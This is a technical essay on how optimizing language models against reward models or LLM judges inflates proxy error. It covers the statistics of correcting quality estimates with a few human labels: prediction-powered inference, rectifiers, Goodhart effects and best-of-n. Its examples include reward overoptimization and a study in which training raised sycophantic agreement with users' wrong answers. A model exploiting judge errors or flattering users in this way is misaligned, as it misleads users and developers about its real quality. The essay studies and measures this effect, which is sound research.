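# Why reward optimization selects for outputs where the proxy's error is largest, and what this does to corrections based on a few human labels

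## Estimating true quality from many proxy scores and a few human labels

Developers of large language models usually finish training by rewarding the model for answers that people like. Human graders are too slow and expensive to score every answer during training, so a second model scores them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect human comparisons between pairs of answers, fit a *reward model* to those comparisons, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores higher. Some developers instead use an *LLM judge*, a general-purpose language model that takes an answer and grading instructions and returns a score.

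An output is a prompt together with a response to it. The proxy score, $S$, is the score that training raises. It stands in for the gold score, $Y$, which is the assessment the developers would rely on for every output if they could, usually a careful human label. The proxy error, $E = S - Y$, is positive when the proxy overrates an output. The policy is the language model in training, treated as a probability distribution over outputs. A checkpoint is a copy of the policy saved during training, and the base policy is the copy from before any optimization against the proxy. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) formulates training as maximizing the expected proxy score, with no term for the gold score, subject to a budget on the KL divergence from the base policy. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the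 base policy's.

So a developer can watch $S$ climb for a whole run without learning whether $Y$ climbs too. In a typical example, *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model, tracked two proxy scores during its RLHF run: the training reward and, every five steps, a reward-model score on held-out prompts.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows how far a proxy score can diverge from true quality. Collecting enough human labels would have cost too much, so the experiment used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's preferences, then optimized policies against the proxies. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. A developer who wants to know whether a checkpoint is before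 or after that peak needs the average of $Y$, and can typically pay for a few hundred labels.

### Putting both scores on one scale

Subtracting $Y$ from $S$ makes sense only if the two share a zero and a unit, and a raw reward-model score has an arbitrary zero. Developers commonly fit reward models under the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ depends only on the difference $S(a) - S(b)$, so adding 5 to every score changes no predicted preference. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) explain in *Poolwise* that training also leaves each prompt with its own arbitrary offset, because the comparisons pair answers to the same prompt. The score's unit is the log-odds of a preference, which has no fixed conversion to a scale such as a five-point human grade.

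Gao and colleagues dealt with this by shifting every reward model so that the initial policy averaged zero, scaling the gold scores to unit variance, and rescaling the proxies against a validation set. The initial policy's average proxy error is then zero, and any later gap between the curves is growth in the error. With human grades, the natural equivalent is to fit a line or curve from raw scores to grades on some labelled outputs from the initial policy, then keep that fit fixed. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) similarly recommends that, when comparing two reward models, each be standardized with the constants that the training run will use.

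A mistake in the zero does little harm because it adds the same amount to every checkpoint's average, and the correction described below removes it. This holds even for offsets that differ by prompt, provided the mix of prompts stays the same. A mistake in the unit does more harm because it can make the measured error grow even when the proxy ranks every output correctly. Suppose $S = 2Y$ exactly. If the average gold score rises from 0.3 to 0.4, the average proxy score rises from 0.6 to 0.8, and the average "error" grows from 0.3 to 0.4. Any claim that proxy error grows during training therefore requires the proxy and gold scores to be in the same unit.

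Subtracting each prompt's average score removes the prompt offsets, but part of what looks like an arbitrary offset is information about quality. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted averages computed from separately generated reference answers, then kept the top-scoring 30 percent of a pool of responses to many prompts. The subtraction made the selected responses worse for all six reward models in their main analysis, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a helpfulness scale from 0 to 4.

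### Prediction-powered inference for a mean

Once the scale is settled, the simplest estimate of average quality is the average proxy score, but it can be badly wrong. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) used GPT-5.2 to judge pairs of chatbot answers and found that it agreed with the human preference in 68.34% of cases. These errors may not cancel out in an average. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) computed ordinary 95% confidence intervals from raw judge scores, and the intervals contained the true value 0% of the time.

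Averaging the human labels alone is right in expectation but imprecise when labels are few. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, uses the labels to measure the proxy's error instead. For the average quality of one checkpoint it goes like this:

1. Sample a large number $N$ of outputs from the checkpoint, score them with the proxy, and average the scores.
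2. Sample a further $n$ outputs from the same checkpoint, obtain both the proxy score and the human label for each, and average $S - Y$. This average is the *rectifier*.
3. Subtract the rectifier from the average in step 1.

In symbols, with tildes marking the unlabelled outputs,

$$\hat\theta \;=\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde S_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\,(S_j - Y_j),$$

and the 95% confidence interval is

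$$\hat\theta \;\pm\; 1.96\,\sqrt{\frac{\hat\sigma^2_{S-Y}}{n} + \frac{\hat\sigma^2_{S}}{N}}\,,$$

where $\hat\sigma^2_{S-Y}$ is the sample variance of the proxy error and $\hat\sigma^2_S$ that of the proxy score. Because $N$ is large, the second term under the root nearly vanishes. The width depends mostly on how much the proxy error varies from output to output. Its average size does not matter at all.

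Take invented numbers. Graders mark outputs from 0 to 1, and the frozen calibration puts $S$ on the same range. A developer scores 10,000 outputs of a checkpoint and finds an average of 0.70. On 300 further outputs, the average proxy score is 0.71 and the average human label is 0.61, so the rectifier is 0.10 and the estimate is $0.70 - 0.10 = 0.60$. Let the standard deviations be 0.20 for $S$, 0.25 for $Y$ and 0.15 for $S - Y$, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.8 between proxy and label. The half-width is then

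$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.15^2}{300} + \frac{0.20^2}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.017.$$

The 300 labels alone give $0.61 \pm 0.028$, and matching the PPI interval without the proxy would take about 790 labels. The raw proxy average has the narrowest interval of the three, $0.70 \pm 0.004$, but that interval is far from the true value.

Savings of this size occur in practice, but they vary a lot. In one test by Angelopoulos and colleagues, PPI needed 189 labelled images to show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, while the ordinary method needed 449. For a question about income and health insurance, PPI needed 5,569 labels and the ordinary method 6,653. If the proxy is poor, PPI can do worse than using the labels alone. In the example, lowering the correlation from 0.8 to 0.3 increases the half-width to 0.031, which is larger than the labels-only half-width.

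Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, repaired that weakness with a weight $\lambda$ on the proxy's contribution:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar Y_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda\,\big(\bar S_{\text{unlabelled}} - \bar S_{\text{labelled}}\big).$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives plain PPI, and $\lambda = 0$ gives the average of the labels. For a mean, the variance is lowest at $\lambda = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(S,Y)}{\mathrm{Var}(S)(1 + n/N)}$. This is 0.97 in the example with the good proxy, so tuning changes almost nothing there. How the developer picks the outputs to label also matters. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) first spread the labels proportionally over ten bands of proxy score. After that, the best fixed-coefficient correction they tried cut the mean squared error by only a further 1.00 to 5.27% in their main comparisons.

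### The guarantee and its condition

The expected value of the first average is $\mathbb{E}[S]$ and that of the rectifier is $\mathbb{E}[S] - \mathbb{E}[Y]$, so subtracting the rectifier from the first average gives an estimate with expected value $\mathbb{E}[Y]$. This holds for any proxy, even a random number generator, though the confidence interval would then be wider. With enough data, the 95% interval contains the true average at least 95% of the time, whatever the proxy.

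The two $\mathbb{E}[S]$ terms cancel only if they are equal, which is why the labelled and unlabelled outputs must come from the same distribution. Angelopoulos and colleagues also require a predictor that is independent of the data, so the labels that trained or calibrated the proxy cannot be reused for the rectifier. The simple interval also assumes that early labels do not influence which outputs are labelled later. Most applications of PPI to AI evaluation fix the sampling scheme in advance, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026). When Liu and colleagues used a pilot batch to guide the rest of the labelling and then pooled all the data, nominal 95% intervals covered the truth only 88.09 to 93.54% of the time.

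A model's output distribution changes at every training step, so PPI needs new labels at each checkpoint. At 300 labels per checkpoint, 40 checkpoints require 12,000 labels. One way to save labels is to measure the rectifier once and keep subtracting it, which makes it a *carried-over rectifier*. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) notes that reusing one calibration set is also tempting when comparing models, because it saves labelling time and cost, but stresses that PPI++ calibration is specific to the model whose responses were used for it.

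What the economy costs is a matter of algebra. Write $\mathbb{E}_0$ for an average over outputs of the base policy and $\mathbb{E}_t$ for an average over outputs of checkpoint $t$. Subtracting the base policy's rectifier from the later checkpoint's proxy average gives, in expectation,

$$\mathbb{E}_t[S] - \mathbb{E}_0[S-Y] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_t[Y] \;+\; \big(\mathbb{E}_t[E] - \mathbb{E}_0[E]\big).$$

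The estimate is off by exactly the change in the average proxy error. Suppose the checkpoint in the example trains further, until its average proxy score is 0.85 and its true average quality is 0.66. The correct rectifier is now 0.19, but the developer uses the old one of 0.10 and gets an estimate of 0.75. If the variances have not changed much, the half-width is still about 0.017, so the developer reports an interval from roughly 0.73 to 0.77, well above the true value of 0.66. Quality improved by 0.06, but the reported gain is 0.15.

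Throughout, the rectifier is the average of $S - Y$, and the estimator subtracts it. A rectifier that is "biased downward" is too small, which makes the quality estimate too *high*. Papers differ in both the sign and what they call a rectifier. *PPI++* and Liu and colleagues write the correction as human label minus prediction and add it, and the original PPI paper switches to that sign in its treatment of label shift. Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026), in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*, use "rectifier" for a difference between two estimates that both use predicted outcomes.

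### Covariate shift and label shift

Statistical methods for reusing old labels on a new population all assume that some part of the old relationship still holds. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (Tasche, 2022) compares the two most common assumptions.

*Covariate shift* means that the mix of items changes while the distribution of the label given an item's observed features (its covariates) stays the same. For example, a chatbot might start to receive more programming questions, but graders would still mark any given answer as they did before. The standard remedy is to weight each old labelled item by its probability under the new distribution divided by its probability under the old one.

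*Label shift* means that the frequencies of the true labels change while the distribution of the features given the label stays fixed. In the ocean images that Angelopoulos and colleagues studied, the share of plankton among the particles differed between 2013 and 2014, but they assumed that plankton looked the same in both years. For a model under evaluation, the corresponding assumption is that correct answers become more common but the judge still passes the same fraction of correct answers and the same fraction of wrong ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the Rogan–Gladen estimator for LLM judges, which uses those two fractions to estimate the true share of correct answers.

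Whether covariate shift holds depends on what one counts as the covariates. Suppose the gold score is a fixed function of the output, $Y = g(x)$: the same graders with the same instructions would give the same response the same mark, no matter which checkpoint wrote it. Then no amount of training can alter the relation between the full output and its label. Optimization changes how often each output occurs and nothing else. It is always covariate shift in the full output, and Tasche lists the general fact among the special cases: if the covariates determine the label, every change of distribution qualifies. (Graders who revise their rubric halfway through a run, or grow wise to a trick, break the premise.)

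This does not help much directly, because a full output is a long string of text and hardly any string turns up twice. In practice people condition on something smaller, and the proxy score is the handy choice. But the average gold score among outputs with proxy score $s$, the *gold-given-proxy relation*, depends on the policy:

$$\mathbb{E}_t[Y \mid S = s] \;=\; \frac{\sum_{x:\,S(x)=s} g(x)\,\pi_t(x)}{\sum_{x:\,S(x)=s} \pi_t(x)},$$

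where $\pi_t(x)$ is the probability of output $x$ at checkpoint $t$. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019) give the general form of this expression in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, to show that covariate shift in some features need not carry over to a summary of them. Say that two sorts of answer earn a proxy score of 0.8: sound answers, which graders would also mark 0.8, and padded ones, which they would mark 0.5. If the base policy produces nine sound answers for every padded one at that score, the average gold score there is 0.77. If a later checkpoint produces them in equal numbers, it is 0.65. Neither the graders nor the judge has changed its mark for any answer.

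Tasche proves that a summary of the features preserves covariate shift for every new distribution that stays within the range of the old one if and only if the summary is *sufficient*, meaning that the full features add nothing to it as a predictor of the label. With a fixed gold function, a proxy score would be sufficient only if all outputs with the same proxy score had the same gold score. Such a proxy would need recalibrating only once, with no new labels at later checkpoints. The theorem requires covariate shift to be preserved for every such distribution, so a proxy score that is not sufficient may still keep the same relation to the gold score under some particular shifts.

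### The argument in three claims

The argument under examination concerns what optimization does to the quantities defined so far. It makes three claims.

1. The shift has a direction. Training that raises the average proxy score moves probability toward outputs that the proxy overrates, so the average proxy error rises as training goes on.
2. Old rectifiers are therefore too small, and a quality estimate that relies on one is too high.
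3. The usual ways of adjusting old labels do not repair this. Reweighting them by proxy score assumes a stable gold-given-proxy relation, label-shift corrections assume stable judge error rates, and optimization disturbs both.

The identity for the carried-over rectifier implies that an old rectifier is too small exactly when the average proxy error has risen. The claim about rectifiers is therefore true exactly when the claim about the direction of the change in error is true, and the only further evidence needed is a measurement of the change's size.

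The claim about repairs is more open to objection. If training changes a policy only according to score, multiplying each output's probability by an exponential function of $S$ (exponential tilting), outputs with equal scores keep their relative frequencies. By a lemma of Tasche's, the gold-given-proxy relation then does not change, so reweighting old labels by proxy score gives the right answer, however much the average error has grown. If training does change the relation, the reweighted estimate is wrong, but not necessarily too high. *Backward Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) shows that the bias left after reweighting by a reduced representation of the input can have either sign.

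## How raising a score raises the average error in it

Developers usually train against a compromise: the average proxy score, minus a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the base policy. This objective has an exact optimum, which Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give in closed form. For each prompt, the optimal policy is an exponential tilt of the base policy, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one:

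$$\pi_\lambda(x) \;=\; \frac{\pi_0(x)\,e^{\lambda S(x)}}{Z(\lambda)}, \qquad Z(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_0\!\left[e^{\lambda S}\right].$$

From here on, $\lambda$ is the strength of the tilt, not the PPI++ weight. It equals one divided by the weight of the penalty. At $\lambda = 0$ the policy is the base policy. If one response scores one point higher than another, the tilt multiplies the ratio of its probability to the other's by $e^\lambda$.

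Real training only approximates a tilt. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm long standard in RLHF, comes close when it runs near convergence on a sufficiently flexible model. An exact tilt is still the right place to start because it selects only on the score, so any growth in the average error must come from how error and score are related.

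### The covariance identity

Take a single prompt for now, and let $g$ be any numerical property of an output, such as its length or its proxy error. The average of $g$ under the tilted policy is

$$\mathbb{E}_\lambda[g] \;=\; \frac{\mathbb{E}_0[g\,e^{\lambda S}]}{\mathbb{E}_0[e^{\lambda S}]}.$$

Differentiating the numerator with respect to $\lambda$ brings down a factor of $S$, which contributes $\mathbb{E}_\lambda[gS]$. Differentiating the denominator contributes $-\mathbb{E}_\lambda[g]\,\mathbb{E}_\lambda[S]$. The sum of the two is a covariance:

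$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_\lambda[g] \;=\; \mathrm{Cov}_\lambda(g, S).$$

The subscript means that the covariance is taken under the current policy, so it can change as training proceeds. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) uses the identity in this form to track how fast probability moves into a region of hard cases. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia prove a version that goes from the base policy to the tilted one in a single step, $\mathbb{E}_\lambda[g] - \mathbb{E}_0[g] = \mathrm{Cov}_0(g, e^{\lambda S})/Z(\lambda)$, and apply it to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief.

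With $g = S$ the derivative is $\mathrm{Var}_\lambda(S)$, which is never negative, so tilting never lowers the average proxy score. With $g = E = S - Y$ it is

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_\lambda[E] \;=\; \mathrm{Cov}_\lambda(E, S) \;=\; \mathrm{Var}_\lambda(S) - \mathrm{Cov}_\lambda(Y, S).$$

The regression line that predicts the gold score from the proxy score has slope $b = \mathrm{Cov}_\lambda(Y,S)/\mathrm{Var}_\lambda(S)$. The average proxy score grows at the rate $\mathrm{Var}_\lambda(S)$, and the average error grows at the rate $(1-b)\,\mathrm{Var}_\lambda(S)$. So a fraction $b$ of each small gain in the average proxy score is real quality, and the remaining $1-b$ is error. The average error rises exactly when $b$ is below 1.

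If the slope is between 0 and 1, quality and error rise together. Developers can easily miss the error in this case because the model does improve, though by less than its score. If the slope is negative, quality falls as the score rises. If it is above 1, the proxy understates the differences in quality between outputs, and tilting reduces the average error.

The slope equals the correlation between $Y$ and $S$ times the ratio of their standard deviations, $\sigma_Y/\sigma_S$. So if a proxy has the same spread as the gold score, its slope is below 1 whenever the correlation is imperfect. This will be true for most developers who put a proxy on the gold scale by matching means and spreads. A constant error, such as a misplaced zero on the proxy's scale, does not affect the slope because its covariance with the score is zero.

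Another way of writing the covariance shows why selection on the score is special:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(E,S) \;=\; \mathrm{Cov}(E,\,Y+E) \;=\; \mathrm{Var}(E) + \mathrm{Cov}(E,Y).$$

The score is the sum of quality and error, so selecting for a high score partly selects for high error. Only a negative covariance between error and quality can cancel the $\mathrm{Var}(E)$ term, and this requires the proxy to tend to underrate good outputs and overrate bad ones.

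A shift in the policy that is unrelated to the error leaves the average error unchanged. Suppose the developer tilts the policy toward British spelling, marked by $T$, and the judge's error $E$ is independent of $T$. The same derivation gives a rate of change of $\mathrm{Cov}(E, T)$, which is zero at every strength, so the average error stays the same however different the outputs look. Similarly, Gao and colleagues observe that some changes to a policy are orthogonal to the reward signal and increase KL divergence without raising the proxy score or the gold score. The change in average error therefore depends on the direction of the shift as well as the distance from the base policy.

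### A Gaussian example

Let the gold score $Y$ and a noise term $U$ be independent normal variables, each with mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy, and let $S = Y + U$, so the proxy error is $U$. The variance of $S$ is 2 and its covariance with $Y$ is 1, so the slope of the regression of $Y$ on $S$ is one half.

Because $e^{\lambda S} = e^{\lambda Y} e^{\lambda U}$, the tilt acts on $Y$ and $U$ separately. Multiplying a standard normal density by $e^{\lambda y}$ and rescaling gives a normal density with mean $\lambda$ and the same variance, so the means of $Y$ and $U$ each rise by $\lambda$. Each shift adds $\lambda^2/2$ nats of KL divergence, for a total of $\lambda^2$.

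| Tilt $\lambda$ | Average proxy score | Average gold score | Average error | KL from base (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Quality improves by two standard deviations at $\lambda = 2$, but half of the reported gain is error. A rectifier measured on the base policy would remove none of that error, because the average error there is zero.

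For normal distributions, the first nat of KL adds as much error as the next three. Other distributions show the same pattern, at least at the start of training. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* gives the KL of a weak tilt as roughly $\tfrac12\lambda^2\,\mathrm{Var}_0(S)$, while the change in average error is roughly proportional to $\lambda$. The error therefore starts out growing with the square root of the KL divergence, and a policy still close to the base can already have a noticeable share of the error it will eventually gain.

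### Best-of-n

Developers can also use a proxy without any training, through *best-of-n* sampling, which draws $n$ responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. This multiplies a response's probability by about $nF^{n-1}$, where $F$ is the fraction of base responses that score no higher than it does, while tilting multiplies the probability by $e^{\lambda S}/Z$. Both weights depend only on the score and increase with it. Shapira and colleagues derive the matching identity for best-of-n, in which the average of any property $g$ changes by $n\,\mathrm{Cov}_0(g, F^{n-1})$. The average error therefore rises if error is positively correlated with $F^{n-1}$.

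The highest of ten independent standard normal draws averages 1.54. In the Gaussian example, the proxy score has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$, so best-of-10 raises its average to about 2.18. Base outputs with proxy score $s$ have an average gold score of $s/2$. Best-of-10 selects only on $s$, so the gain again splits equally into 1.09 of quality and 1.09 of error.

The standard formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n is

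$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

which gives 1.40 nats for $n = 10$. A tilt with the same KL has $\lambda = 1.18$ and a proxy average of 2.37, slightly more than best-of-10 achieves, as it must be, since tilting is the best possible use of a KL budget. Beirami and colleagues show that the formula is really an upper bound. It is nearly exact when the $n$ draws are unlikely to contain the same response twice. With only two equally likely responses, the true divergence can never exceed $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, while the formula grows without limit.

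### The optimizer's curse and regressional Goodhart

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described this effect in decision analysis. It considers a decision maker who estimates the values of several alternatives and picks the one with the highest estimate. Each estimate is unbiased, meaning that it equals the true value on average, whatever that value is. But the chosen alternative's true value is, on average, lower than its estimate. With three alternatives of equal true value and independent normal errors, the expected gap is 0.85 standard deviations of the estimates. With ten it is 1.54, the same as in the best-of-10 calculation, because this is the same calculation without the differences in quality.

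Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a proof that doesn't assume normal distributions. Here, "the pick" means the alternative with the highest estimate, and "the best" means the one with the highest true value.

1. The true value of the pick is at most that of the best. So the pick's estimate minus its own true value is at least the pick's estimate minus the best's true value.
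2. The pick's estimate is at least the best's estimate. So that last difference is at least the best's estimate minus the best's true value.
3. The estimates are unbiased, so the best's estimate minus its true value averages zero. The pick's overestimate therefore averages zero or more.

Smith and Winkler also found that the optimizer's curse is smaller when the true values lie far apart, because noise then determines the choice less often. It is also smaller when the errors are positively correlated, because an error shared by all the alternatives does not affect which one is chosen.

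Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, carried the idea over to optimization in general. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and they separated several mechanisms behind it. *Regressional Goodhart* is the one at work in the Gaussian example: with a metric equal to the goal plus noise, selecting for high values of the metric also selects for high noise. Gao and colleagues put the size of the effect into a formula. If the gold score and the noise are independent and normal, then

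$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid S = s] \;=\; \mathbb{E}[Y] + \big(s - \mathbb{E}[Y] - \mathbb{E}[U]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)+\mathrm{Var}(U)}.$$

The fraction at the end is the slope $b$. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) starts from the same model and concludes that a policy's expected gold score is a fixed fraction of its expected proxy score. Because that fraction is positive, the expected gold score could never fall as the expected proxy score rose if regressional Goodhart were the only mechanism. Gao and colleagues' gold scores did eventually fall, so some other mechanism was also at work.

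How much of this holds without normal distributions depends on the upper tail of the error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if error and quality are independent and both have light tails, and quality has no upper limit, then quality under the optimal policy grows without bound as the KL penalty shrinks. If the error has a heavy tail, the average of $e^{\lambda S}$ is infinite, so the tilted policy does not exist, and some policies reach an arbitrarily high average proxy score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. Very high scores then come almost entirely from very large errors. The paper also shows that when the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than that of quality, average quality among outputs scoring above a threshold returns to the base average as the threshold rises. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds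 that when errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, proxy and goal even become negatively correlated among the top scores.

Current reward models seem to have light-tailed errors, which is the safer case. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 samples from Llama 7B-chat with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha and found that the scores were approximately normally distributed, which suggests light-tailed errors. But their reassuring theorem also assumes that error and quality are independent, and they say this assumption probably fails in practice.

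### Whether optimization finds the largest errors

The weight $e^{\lambda S}$ depends only on the score, so tilting multiplies the probabilities of two outputs with equal scores by the same factor, even if one deserves its score and the other does not. *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on a term that Yudkowsky coined, gives a popular summary of the mechanism, in which optimizing a proxy "seeks out upward divergence" of the proxy from the true value, even if the proxy is locally an unbiased estimator. This goes further than the covariance identity does and, taken literally, is wrong about tilting.

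Suppose the judge gives 0.50 to a worthless answer that graders would mark 0, and 0.95 to an excellent answer that graders would mark 0.85. The errors are 0.50 and 0.10. If 0.95 is the highest score available, strong optimization almost eliminates the worthless answer and ends with an average error of 0.10. Large errors on outputs with middling scores are a problem for anyone using the judge to grade, but training makes those outputs rarer.

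Stated accurately, the slogan is about the average error at each score, $h(s) = \mathbb{E}_0[E \mid S = s]$. Under a tilt on a single prompt, the policy's average error is the average of $h$ over the tilted distribution of scores. If $h$ increases across all scores, the average error rises at every strength of optimization, for both tilting and best-of-n. If $h$ is flat, the average error stays the same. If $h$ falls and then rises, the average error can also fall and then rise as optimization gets stronger.

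*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a three-output example of this last case. Two ordinary outputs each have a base probability of 49%, and their true qualities are 0.9 and 0.6. The proxy scores them 0.62 and 0.48, which is too low but in the right order. A third output has a base probability of 2%, a true quality of only 0.4, and the highest proxy score, 0.64. If we treat proxy score and true quality as being on the same scale, tilting gives the following averages.

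| Tilt $\lambda$ | Share of the rare output | Average proxy score | Average quality | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 | −0.19 |
| 25 | 6% | 0.62 | 0.86 | −0.24 |
| 160 | 50% | 0.63 | 0.65 | −0.02 |
| 300 | 94% | 0.64 | 0.43 | +0.21 |

Under the base policy the regression slope is about 1.95, so the average error falls at first. Early on, probability moves mostly from the worse ordinary output to the better one, and the proxy understates the difference between them. The covariance changes sign later, when the worse ordinary output has almost gone and the remaining choice is between a good answer and a rare bad one with a slightly higher score. A developer who measured the covariance on the base policy would have predicted the wrong direction for the later part of the run. Shapira and colleagues warn of the same reversal in sycophancy, where rare responses with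 extremely high rewards can flip the sign as the tilt gets stronger.

The errors an optimizer reaches also depend on which policies it can choose. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) analyzed a small model with two proxies whose largest overrating was the same, 0.9. Proxy A overrated rare, poor outputs, while proxy B's largest error was on an output that was already common. Under proxy A, an unrestricted tilt first raised true reward from 0.31 to about 0.67, then lowered it to 0.40 at $\lambda = 20$. A restricted family of policies, which could not concentrate freely on single outputs, ended at a true reward of 0.60 and a proxy reward of 0.79, a much smaller gap than the worst available. The restriction did not protect against proxy B's error in this way, and at one budget true reward was 0.04 while proxy reward was 0.87.

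### The reply from calibration

Regressional Goodhart is predictable, so a developer can allow for it in advance. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects to calling it a Goodhart effect, because the statistical relation between proxy and goal still holds under selection. In the Gaussian example, training makes outputs with a proxy score of 4 more common but doesn't change their average gold score, which stays at 2.

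Suppose, then, that the developer replaces every score $s$ with the average gold score of base outputs that have that score. The new proxy is calibrated: $\mathbb{E}_0[Y \mid S] = S$. It follows that

$$\mathrm{Cov}_0(Y, S) \;=\; \mathrm{Cov}_0\big(\mathbb{E}_0[Y \mid S],\, S\big) \;=\; \mathrm{Var}_0(S),$$

so the slope is exactly 1 and the covariance between error and score is zero. It remains zero, too. A tilt on one prompt leaves the gold-given-proxy relation unchanged, so the proxy is still calibrated at every later $\lambda$, and the average error stays at zero however hard the developer optimizes.

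In the Gaussian example the calibrated proxy is $S/2$. Tilting by $S/2$ at twice the strength produces the policies in the earlier table, but at a KL of 4 the proxy and gold averages are now both 2, so the average error is zero. Smith and Winkler recommend the same remedy for the optimizer's curse, which is to combine the noisy estimates with prior estimates by Bayes' rule. *Embedded Agency* (2019) also gives this advice for regressional Goodhart.

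This is consistent with the optimizer's curse, in which unbiased estimates still lead to disappointment, because an unbiased estimate need not be calibrated. An estimate $S$ is unbiased if it is right on average for any given true value $Y$, so that $\mathbb{E}[S \mid Y] = Y$. It is calibrated if the true value equals the estimate on average for any given estimate, so that $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid S] = S$. The original proxy in the Gaussian example is unbiased but not calibrated.

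Manheim and Garrabrant write that regressional Goodhart "cannot be avoided", which is true of the lost quality. For a KL of 4, a perfect proxy would have raised the gold average to 2.83 instead of 2, and recalibrating the noisy proxy does not recover the difference. But the proxy's overestimate of quality can be avoided, so optimizing an imperfect proxy does not necessarily inflate its average error.

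The reply is sound, but its premise is harder to establish than it looks. In the earlier PPI example, the correlation and standard deviations give a slope of $0.8 \times 0.25/0.20 = 1$. The best PPI++ weight, 0.97, is this slope with a small adjustment for sample size, so a developer who tunes PPI++ has already estimated it. With a slope of 1, the average error should have stayed near 0.10, but it grew to 0.19 as training continued. This growth is consistent with the estimated slope for two reasons.

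Training shifts probability among the responses to each prompt but does not choose the prompts, so the drift depends on the covariance *within* prompts, averaged over them. A slope calculated on all the outputs together mixes in differences between prompts. Let the proxy score be $A + W$, where $A$ is fixed by the prompt, $W$ varies between responses, and both are independent standard normals. Let the gold score be $1.5A + 0.5W$. Over all outputs, the slope of the gold score on the proxy score is $(1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1$, so the proxy is perfectly calibrated. But training can only raise $W$, and half of every gain in $W$ is error. The developer can check for this without extra labels by subtracting from each labelled response's proxy score the average proxy score of many unlabelled responses to the same prompt, then calculating the slope of the gold score on the difference.

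The other reason is that few base samples score in the high range toward which training pushes the policy. In the Gaussian example, a policy at $\lambda = 1$ has an average proxy score of 2, and about 8% of base outputs score at least that high, so 300 base labels include about 24 of them. At $\lambda = 2$ the average is 4. Half of the optimized policy's outputs score above that, but only 0.23% of base outputs do, so 300 labels include fewer than one on average. A calibration curve fitted to those labels must extrapolate to this region. The extrapolation is safe in the example because the distributions are assumed to be normal. For real outputs, the proxy's relation to the goal may differ at extreme proxy values from the one observed in ordinary cases, a failure Manheim and Garrabrant call *extremal Goodhart*.

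*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model in which this rise in average error is the only problem. The base policy almost always produces a good output, worth 0, which the judge scores correctly. With small probability $\epsilon$ it produces one of $K$ bad outputs, each worth −1, which the judge scores at $\gamma > 0$. The average error under the base policy is only $\epsilon(1+\gamma)$, so the judge looks well calibrated. But the bad outputs have the highest score, so a strong tilt toward high scores moves nearly all the probability to them. If each label corrects the judge only on the labelled output, on the order of $(K/\epsilon)\log K$ labels are needed when they are drawn from the base policy, while on the order of $K \log K$ suffice when they are drawn from a better-chosen distribution.

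Their experiment on sycophancy had the same structure. A language model answered trivia questions after a user had endorsed a wrong answer, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. The base model was wrong on 3.1% of the questions. Tilting it toward answers the judge scored highly, at strength 4, raised this to 37.7%. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on samples from the base model left the error rate above 33%, because 97% of those labels went to correct answers. When half of the 256 labels went to wrong answers instead, the error rate fell to 2.1%.

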